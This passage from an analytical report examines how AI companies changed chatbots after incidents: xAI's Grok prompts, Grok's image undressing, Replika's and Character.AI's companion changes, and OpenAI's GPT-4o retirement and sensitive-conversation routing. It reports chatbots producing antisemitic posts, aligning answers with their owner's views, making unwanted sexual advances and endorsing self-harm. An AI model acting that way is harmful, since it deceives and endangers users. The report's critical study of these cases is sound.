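Grok 4, released that week, had a separate prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) noted on July 11 that this prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims, using the same sentence that xAI had removed from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts.

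These lines changed Grok's answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, to Grok under each of its published prompts, as The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the instructions caused much of the shift.

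Deleting the retired lines was justified under the necessity test because Grok was spreading hatred of Jews on a public network. While the cause was unknown, switching off Grok's replies was the smallest step certain to stop this, and xAI could switch them on again once it had deleted the lines. xAI should have paused the replies sooner, because staff had seen them that morning. Users then waited more than three days for an explanation, but unlike the one xAI gave in May, it included the faulty wording. No outsider had the power to review the repair. The reversals in February and May were even smaller steps because each restored earlier wording.

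The permission to be politically incorrect fails the first three questions. It did not stop any ongoing harm. xAI had removed the line on July 9 and could have left it out, which would have been less drastic. The permission also had no end date. xAI did publish it, but announced the new prompt in the same thread as the fix, so readers could easily mistake a political choice for part of it.

xAI could reply that every chatbot's instructions contain political assumptions, that the earlier prompt had its own, and that a company may decide what character its product has. Many X users may also have wanted a less cautious Grok. These are reasonable arguments for changing Grok's politics, but none of them required a decision that week. xAI could have asked users about the wording while it left the line out.

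The "independent analysis" instruction of July 15 is easier to defend. When asked for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 had been searching X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner. The new instruction addressed this fault and reduced Musk's influence over the answers. xAI wrote in the prompt file that it was working on a fix to the model itself, which made the instruction a temporary repair, but it gave no date for removing it.

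Another patch that week addressed a problem the incident had caused. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its identity. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a later version of the prompt, which adds that Grok must reject any of its own vulgar past answers that turn up in a search. Each repair lengthened the prompt and added an instruction whose side effects xAI had to check.

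### How far published prompts can be trusted

Most developers disclose less than xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of eight developers, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly favored transparency about system prompts, though the control they wanted depended on which chatbot behavior the prompt governed.

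A public record lets outsiders notice a change quickly. Willison quoted the July 15 additions the same day. Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025) had reported the July 6 instructions by 3 a.m. Pacific time on July 8, twelve hours before xAI stopped the antisemitic replies. The record also made the New York Times test possible.

But the published prompt was not the one in use on July 8. On July 10, Willison had guessed that the published lines about biased media and political incorrectness were to blame. Two days later xAI blamed other instructions, and in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison showed that the sentence about offending people had never appeared in the published history. He considered xAI's manual updates to the repository inadequate and urged the company to publish every new prompt automatically.

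The mismatch also limits the New York Times test, which could show what the published instructions do but not what @grok users received on a given day. The reporters ran the test through the API, the interface that programmers use, which may not behave like the chatbot interface (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026).

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument about migration. Around the end of October 2025, Grok 4's scores on its website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Between November 8 and 11, they were almost always between 70 and 75, while the average through the API stayed at about 25. Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's prompts on November 7, but the researchers found no official notice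 of a change.

The researchers called this a "silent patch". Their first two rounds were exploratory, and they could not identify the cause. A change of model is another possible explanation, because a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, scored exactly 70 through the API later that month. If xAI had begun routing website visitors to that model, even a complete, up-to-date record of prompts would not have revealed the switch. By February 2026 the website was running Grok 4.1 Fast and answered 0 in 13 of 15 trials, while the same model still gave 75 through the API. The researchers again found no public explanation.

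A published prompt may also be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five prompts published by Anthropic with leaked versions and found that the leaked ones were five to eight times as long. Tool-use instructions outweighed safety instructions in the leaked versions, while the reverse was true in the published ones. Leaks are hard to authenticate, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic omits the descriptions of Claude's tools from the prompts it publishes.

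Better records could solve part of this problem. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a research review, observes that frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which version was active when. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes logs that link each answer to the exact prompt behind it. With such a log, anyone who received a "MechaHitler" reply could have discovered that the instructions behind it were missing from GitHub. Companies that keep prompts secret to protect them from attack could still let an independent auditor inspect them, as *AISPA* (2026) recommends. The auditor would also need to see the surrounding code and the record of model changes, because a prompt does not show how a model was trained.

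### Image limits under pressure

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok got an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X, according to an AFP report carried in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. People used it to digitally undress women and children in photos. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such images, cites an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

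Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). X first limited Grok's image tools to paying users, which critics called "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). Two days later Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told Parliament that X was acting to comply with British law, and X announced further measures that night.

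X's statement announced restrictions that differed in where they applied. It barred the @grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Media Leader understood this ban to apply worldwide in *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. X also blocked all users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal, according to the wording in Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing*. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, misread the editing ban as limited to those countries too, so a woman trying to find out whether strangers could still alter her photograph would probably have struggled to tell from the announcement.

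The measures also had gaps. On the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), noted that the changes did not cover the separate Grok assistant within X. Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results. As in July, he emphasized what users had done to Grok, but they could alter other people's pictures without hacking, using a button made for that purpose.

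Under the necessity test, xAI was justified in acting without consulting the public, but it did too little. Serious harm was under way on a huge scale. Charging for the tool reduced the number of people who could use it, but anyone willing to pay still could. No small change would have been enough. xAI could have switched off all editing of images of real people on the first day, when the feature was only a few weeks old, and restored it once the safeguards worked.

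Outsiders could have helped most before Christmas. Any child-protection group asked about a button that edits strangers' photographs would probably have spotted the danger in a day. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. The European Commission opened its own investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the law's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal.

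This is the only one of the four episodes in which an outside body with legal powers reviewed the fix. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and the pressure has had some effect. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that by October 2026 SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had also stopped British users of the standalone Grok from viewing, generating or sharing pornography. It adds that Reuters had earlier found Grok still producing sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

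The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. The Commission's investigation was still open that week. Ofcom had finished gathering evidence by October, according to its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, but had not reached even a provisional finding nine months after opening its case.

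## Companion apps: Replika in 2023 and Character.AI in 2025

A companion app offers a chatbot that plays a lasting character, such as a friend or a romantic partner. Some users talk to the same character for years, so a safety fix that changes the character can hurt people who were not affected by the original problem. In February 2023 Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay and did not warn users first. In October 2025 Character.AI, an app on which anyone can create a character, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and gave them about four weeks' notice.

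### An order for Italy and a change for everyone

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, originally meant the app to bring back a friend who had died. According to the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), the company claimed 2 million users by March 2023, including 250,000 paying subscribers. For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make their Replika a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. The paid version included erotic roleplay, in which the user and the chatbot act out a sexual scene in text.

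On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites journalists' tests of the app and the authority's own checks. Anyone could open an account by giving a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block people who said they were underage, and it gave them replies that the authority considered wholly unsuitable for children. App stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms excluded only children under 13 and required other minors to have a parent's permission.

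The order took effect as soon as Luka received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. Since a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, Luka had to block the service in Italy. The Garante's president issued the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. Such an order lapses unless the authority's board ratifies it at its next suitable meeting, which must be held within 30 days. The British emergency powers behind the necessity test similarly allow quick action that expires.

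The order covered only Italy, but soon after the Garante announced it, users in other countries found that their Replikas changed the subject when they suggested sex. Kuyda told Tong that this had nothing to do with the order or with pressure from investors. She said she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards and wanted to allow nothing more explicit than "PG-13 romance". The timing suggests that the order mattered, and Tong notes that many leading venture investors avoid businesses connected with pornography, but neither fact proves Luka's motive.

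Luka's own customers had also complained. In January, users told Vice that their Replikas were making unwanted sexual advances, even in the free version. One man said his had tried to roleplay a rape scene after he told it to stop. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that some reviewers had complained since 2021 that the app pursued erotic roleplay even after they told it they were underage. Luka therefore had good reason to restrict sexual content in some way, regardless of what the Garante did.

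### A company rule that looked like rejection

Kuyda's only public explanation in those first weeks was a post on Replika's Reddit forum about "additional safety measures and filters to support more types of friendship and companionship". She did not describe the filters. PC Gamer found no official announcement or patch notes on the removal of erotic roleplay. The administrator of a Facebook group told users that the feature was "dead", claiming to have heard this from Luka. When Vice tried the app, the chatbot mostly deflected sexual requests one Tuesday but was more willing the next day, so users could not tell whether they were seeing a policy, an experiment or a fault.

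The wording of the refusals made this worse. When users suggested sex, the chatbots answered, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." This made a company rule sound like the character's own preference, and people who had spent years with that character took it as rejection. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had designated his Replika as his wife, told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self". Andrew McCarroll, who had started using the app with his wife's approval while she was physically and mentally unwell, said it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his Replika.

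Luka could have shown a notice outside the conversation saying when the company had removed the feature and that it had done so for everyone. Users would then have known that the company had made the decision and that they had done nothing wrong. The notice would have taken no longer to write than the vague post. While Luka stayed silent, the Reddit forum's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines.

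Kuyda argued that Luka had never promised adult content and that users had found ways to have conversations Replika was not built for. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, disagreed, telling Tong that Replika had embraced sexual roleplay after realizing it could bring in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex, but acknowledged that it had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures. Vice describes advertisements aimed at lonely people that offered "spicy selfies" to those who paid. Luka had sold intimacy to these people, so it could hardly treat their distress as a misunderstanding of the product.

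### The return of the old version on March 24

On March 24, 2023, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. Tong reports in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that Kuyda wrote that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many users, and that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who had joined later would not get this option, but Luka planned a separate app for them for romantic relationships, with advice from relationship experts and psychologists.

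Luka did not describe the restored feature consistently. Business Insider (2023) quoted the company as saying it was bringing back "version history" for older users and would still not support erotic content. On March 30 the outlet corrected its story, withdrawing its statement that Replika had restored erotic roleplay. But Butterworth had already switched to the old version and immediately found it sexual again. On March 31 Luka wrote to the Garante that it now restricted sexual conversations to users who had been active on February 1. It listed this restriction among its responses to the Italian order, which seems inconsistent with Kuyda's claim that the clean-up had nothing to do with Italy. However, the letter described the rules after the partial reversal, so it does not establish why Luka acted in February.

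The cutoff date suited people grieving for a companion, because anyone who joined later had no earlier relationship to lose, but it was a poor way to protect children. Everyone eligible had signed up before the app checked ages, so under the announced terms a 15-year-old who joined in January could switch back, while a 40-year-old who joined in February could not. Luka told the Garante that it was also improving its automated checks for likely minors, which may have caught some of the eligible children.

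Butterworth soon began to worry that the developers would forget the old version and let it become obsolete. Restoring a version "exactly the way it was" does create this problem, because updating it may change the character again, but leaving it alone means its users miss later safety improvements.

### What a legal order excuses

The order took immediate effect, so Luka had good reason not to consult anyone before it blocked Replika in Italy. The company could still have told Italian users the same day what had happened and which authority had required it. The order did not excuse Luka's failure to consult or inform users outside Italy, and Kuyda could not have cited it as a reason, since she denied that it had influenced her.

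Luka could still have argued that waiting was risky. The Garante was applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the whole European Union, so other authorities might have issued similar orders. But the Garante's main objection was that children could use the app unchecked. Fear of further orders was therefore a much stronger reason to introduce age checks everywhere at once than to remove a feature for paying adults in the United States.

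The Garante, unlike Luka, formally reviewed its own emergency order. On June 14, 2023, Luka offered to relaunch in Italy with a free version and a paid one that allowed romance but not sex. On June 22, the Garante suspended the order on several conditions, according to its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to ask for a date of birth on every registration page, stop children it had turned away from immediately entering a different date, and give users a way to report inappropriate content.

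In its final decision of April 10, 2025, the Garante found that Luka had been breaking the GDPR in several ways on the day of the original order. Luka's privacy policy did not properly identify a legal basis for each use of personal data, and the company had no system for checking users' ages. In a press release on May 19, the Garante announced a fine of 5 million euros and a new inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

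Even then, the age checks had gaps. A child could register with a false date of birth, then change it to the real one and keep the account. A child the app had turned away could avoid the 24-hour wait by using a private browsing window and another email address. Luka had removed a feature for adults around the world within days, but two years later it still did not reliably keep children out.

An appeal was pending when the Garante published its Replika decision. In March 2026 the Court of Rome upheld a separate appeal against the Garante's November 2024 decision on OpenAI, according to a notice on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The breaches in the Replika case concerned privacy information, the legal basis for using data, and age checks, not subscribers' loss of part of a service they had paid for. Some of those subscribers got refunds, according to users who spoke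 to Vice.

### Measuring the loss

In 2026 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of how users react when a chatbot they are attached to changes. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and the 30 days after two updates. The updates were Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o.

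The researchers classified each post as positive, neutral or negative and identified its main emotion, such as anger, sadness or enjoyment. They also recorded whether the writer explicitly expressed a loss and whether the post mentioned mental health.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
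| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |
| Advance notice | None of the specific change | OpenAI advertised the release |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common on both forums. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas compares these reactions to those that follow the end of a human relationship.

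The mental health figures are shares of the posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, which were only some of the posts on the forum, so they do not mean that a fifth of Replika's users had a crisis. The researchers looked for terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", which De Freitas stresses are features of language and not clinical assessments. A post saying that Replika used to help with depression could count the same as one from someone in immediate danger.

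It is also hard to estimate from the rise in negative posts how many people became unhappy, because members who were already unhappy may have posted more often. Suppose 100 forum members each write one post a week, and 13 of the posts are negative. After an update, nobody changes their mind, but the 13 unhappy members post four times as often. They write 52 of the week's 139 posts, so the negative share rises to 37%, almost exactly the level on the Replika forum. This is an extreme case, and the accounts that Tong and Vice collected leave little doubt that many people did become unhappier.

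De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on Reddit are self-selected, tend to be heavy users and do not represent the public. He suspects that the reactions come partly from users' circumstances, such as having few offline friends, and partly from the apps' design. He expects the average person to react less strongly. Boles also cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection, so even a mild reaction could affect many people.

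The negative share rose by 25 points on the Replika forum and by 13 points on the ChatGPT forum. The study does not establish whether OpenAI's advance publicity accounts for the smaller rise. Replika is designed for intimacy and ChatGPT is a general assistant, which could explain the gap on its own. Testing whether notice helps would require two groups of users of the same app, one warned and one not.

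The study gives developers reason to count grief among the harms of a sudden change, but no reason to leave a dangerous companion alone. Scientific American describes a Replika user who asked whether they should cut themselves with a razor and was told yes. Another asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and Replika replied "it would, yes". Removing erotic roleplay did not address answers like these. De Freitas thinks attachment can give people security and make them more resilient, but he worries that the company can harm attached users by changing the product.

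### Character.AI's four weeks

Character.AI made its announcement on October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, according to Fortune (2025). Families had filed a growing number of these cases over the previous year. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who fell in love with a chatbot. He talked to it for days at a time, sharing confidences and sexual fantasies. When his mother confiscated his phone because he had misbehaved at school, he sank into despair. After his death, she came to believe he had been experiencing both withdrawal and grief.

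The mother's interpretation cannot establish what caused her son's death. But if she is right, both the attachment and the sudden separation put him at risk, so a company that closes such chats overnight could endanger many other users by separating them just as suddenly.

Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 on November 25, 27 days after the announcement. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. To replace open-ended chat, it planned to offer them other activities, such as making videos, stories and streams with characters. To identify users under 18, it combined its own model with outside tools, such as those of the identity-checking company Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists November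 25 as the date the ban began.

Character.AI also sought more outside views than Luka had before its change. Neowin mentions feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and a company spokesperson told KQED that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety. This would count as consultation if their advice could still change the plan. Neither account mentions the company asking the teenagers who were about to lose their companions, although these users could have explained which parts of the service they relied on and what would make the ending easier.

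A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned before the deadline that the ban itself might make some young people more likely to harm themselves, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban, while others questioned whether the age checks would work. No one could yet know the ban's effects, because open-ended chat had not yet closed. Assessing the ban fairly would require following the teenagers who lost access, including any who moved to another app with weaker protections.

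### How fast, and for whom

Phasing out a harmful feature exposes people to it for longer than shutting it down immediately. Suppose a feature contributes to one serious crisis a day, and the company reduces its use steadily to zero over 28 days. If the risk falls in step with use, about 14 crises happen that an immediate shutdown would have avoided. The phase-out is therefore better only if a sudden shutdown would have caused more than about 14 extra crises through shock and loss. A company can only estimate these numbers, but it can ask clinicians and its own support staff before choosing a schedule.

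This reasoning applies when the people at risk from the feature are also the ones attached to it. It would not have justified a gradual end to Grok's undressing of people in photographs, because the victims were not the users and gained nothing from a delay. A company can also close a risky feature to new accounts immediately, which causes no grief because those users have not formed an attachment, and still give existing users notice. Luka adopted a similar policy in March 2023, after it had already harmed existing users.

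Luka's change fails the necessity test mainly because it was too broad. The risk to children was serious, and Replika's unwanted sexual advances affected adults too. But Luka could have introduced age checks, kept sexual content out of the free version and stopped Replika from starting sexual conversations. In June 2023 it told the Garante that payment card details could serve as an additional age check. Children can borrow a card, but this method would have protected most of them while leaving most subscribers' companions unchanged. The change was reversible, and Luka partly reversed it, but the company had announced no end date and given users no clear explanation. No outside body reviewed the change for users beyond Italy.

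Character.AI's restriction was better matched to the danger than Replika's. It applied to the age group named in the lawsuits, and a narrower filter on sexual content would not have stopped a boy from spending days confiding in a chatbot. The company could have kept a short daily limit instead of ending the chats, but that would have preserved some harmful attachments along with harmless conversations. With young people's lives possibly at stake, closing open-ended chat was defensible, provided the age checks worked. Giving weeks of notice and gradually lowering the daily limit made the closure itself less likely to cause harm.

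Character.AI's ban on teenagers chatting had no end date. The lawsuits were about harm the chatbots had allegedly already done, so they were not designed to review how the ban affected teenagers who had used the app safely. Luka's subscribers were adults who could cancel their payments, and they got their Replika companions back within two months. Teenagers have less influence over a company that has decided not to let them chat, so they have a greater need for an outside review on a fixed date, with access to the company's data on what happened after November 25.

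## The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o, and the routing of sensitive conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new model, GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after they protested. The following month it began routing some of their emotional messages to other models without showing them that the model had changed. OpenAI presented the replacement as a better product and the routing as a way to prevent harm, so the two changes need separate justifications.

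### One day in August

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 arrived on August 7, 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models that day, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. There was no transition period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, so users lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts.

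OpenAI wanted to get rid of a confusing menu that had users choose among models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Many had stayed with the default. GPT-5, the replacement, automatically chose a suitable model for each request, but this mechanism broke for part of launch day, when many people were trying GPT-5 for the first time. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

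Altman gave way within about a day, announcing on August 8 that Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. On August 12 OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for everyone on a paid plan, from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $200, but not for free users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

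Large customers had more protection from the start. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* noted that companies on the Enterprise plan could still use all the old models. OpenAI also promised advance notice to developers who build products on its API.

### Fifteen days' notice

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said people had asked for GPT-4o back because they liked its warmth and needed time to move creative work to another model. It also said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered a better personality and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

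The 0.1% figure makes the demand look smaller than it was. If OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's users, it included many on the free plan who could not choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is likely to mean hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI has given very different amounts of notice for different models and customers:

| Model | Who lost it | Announced | Removed | Notice |
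|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most ChatGPT users | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o | Developers using the API | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o | Paying ChatGPT users | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Paying ChatGPT users | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | Paying ChatGPT users | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

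Fifteen days is hard to call "plenty of notice", since it is less than one monthly billing period. In its written policy, *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. It says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and advises developers not to build critical products on them. Subscribers who had used GPT-4o every day for a year got about as much notice as developers may get for a preview model.

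According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business and education customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. This gave them seven more weeks to rebuild their tools. A novelist who had spent months adapting to GPT-4o's habits also had work to move, but had to do it by February 13.

OpenAI later gave longer notice for GPT-4.5 and o3, which suggests that it could have given GPT-4o's users more time. It did not explain why o3's users got three times as long as GPT-4.5's, although both models had limited usage. Cost may be part of the reason, since Altman had said in August 2025 that GPT-4.5 used a lot of computing hardware. OpenAI does not appear to have made longer notice a rule for ChatGPT. It announced GPT-5.5's retirement on October 14, 2026, and Releasebot's copy of the release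 notes has no earlier entry warning of it, though the company may have given notice elsewhere.

### What the campaign asked for

People who wanted GPT-4o back used the hashtag #Keep4o on X. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025, and two researchers coded them all by hand. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it as a tool; 6% did both. More than half fit none of the study's ten categories. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, described its removal without notice as "a huge blow to business".

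Lai also used a keyword search to test whether complaints about lost choice went together with demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. The share using rights or consent language was 51.6% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. All the posts came from 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Still, the pattern suggests that some users were angry about how OpenAI made the change, and that a better replacement would not have fixed this.

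Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by what they demanded, and a post could make several demands. Of the 27,560 posts that demanded something, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted continued access to GPT-4o. 21% objected to changes in the model's behavior, including routing, and 12% asked for a fairer transition, for example with longer notice or an adequate replacement. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. The exact figures are provisional because Wu has not yet tested the sorting against human readers.

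Posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had given some notice that time. Longer notice might have helped people move their work, but those who saw GPT-4o as a companion would still have lost it.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners wrote that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model they could have chosen for free users. An AI-based tool scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

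GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41), but its advice was less safe (9.28 against 9.70). Both differences were larger in some conversations. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for safe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

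These results do not prove that the campaigners imagined the difference. The researchers used their own scoring tool, and most empathy scores were so high that the tool may not distinguish warm answers from merely polite ones. They also tested the models through the API with a short standard prompt, so the scripts could not reproduce a year of conversations. The crisis scores are more relevant to what OpenAI did next, because they suggest that GPT-4o was more likely to miss danger in some of the conversations people valued most.

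### How the routing worked

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. A week later, on September 2, the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found in tests that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

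The system used a router that OpenAI had recently introduced to choose between fast models and reasoning models. Suppose a subscriber selects GPT-4o and talks about work, then writes that life no longer seems worth living. If the router detects signs of acute distress, it sends that message to a reasoning model, whose answer appears in the same conversation. When the subscriber goes back to talking about work, GPT-4o can answer again.

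Users noticed that GPT-4o's answers had changed before OpenAI told them about the routing. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "the strong reactions to 4o responses". In his statement, quoted by Willison (2025), he said that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system, which worked on each message separately, and that any switch between models was temporary. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

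This was less than Altman had promised in August, when he said OpenAI would make it clearer which model was answering. A user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. Even then, asking may not reveal the switch, because the router handles each message separately. The question "Which model are you?" is not a sign of distress, so the router could send it back to GPT-4o, and a correct answer would not show that another model had written the previous reply.

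Turley also described the trigger more broadly than the September 2 announcement had. The announcement gave acute distress as its example, while Turley wrote of conversations that "touch on sensitive and emotional topics". Those topics include a bereavement, a divorce or a sad scene in a novel, all of which a person can discuss without being in danger.

On October 3 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognize distress better. OpenAI said the updated model handled sensitive conversations as well as the reasoning model did, so the router would send them to GPT-5 Instant instead and users would get answers sooner. The change applied to people who had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or any model without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o. OpenAI still told users which model was in use only when they asked.

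### Figures on people in crisis

On October 27, just over three weeks after the update, OpenAI published its results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and a technical supplement, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company estimated how many users showed signs of crisis and how often the model's answers did not fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines.

| Type of conversation | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in bad answers since GPT-5's August 15 version | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
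|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings in the top row covered difficult mental health conversations more generally. The 0.15% in the second row is the share of users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users Willison cited in August. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

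More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work. They wrote ideal answers, analyzed the model's responses, rated their safety and advised on the general approach. OpenAI was consulting them, since their views could change how the model answered. But it did not report asking them or users whether it should switch models without a visible notice.

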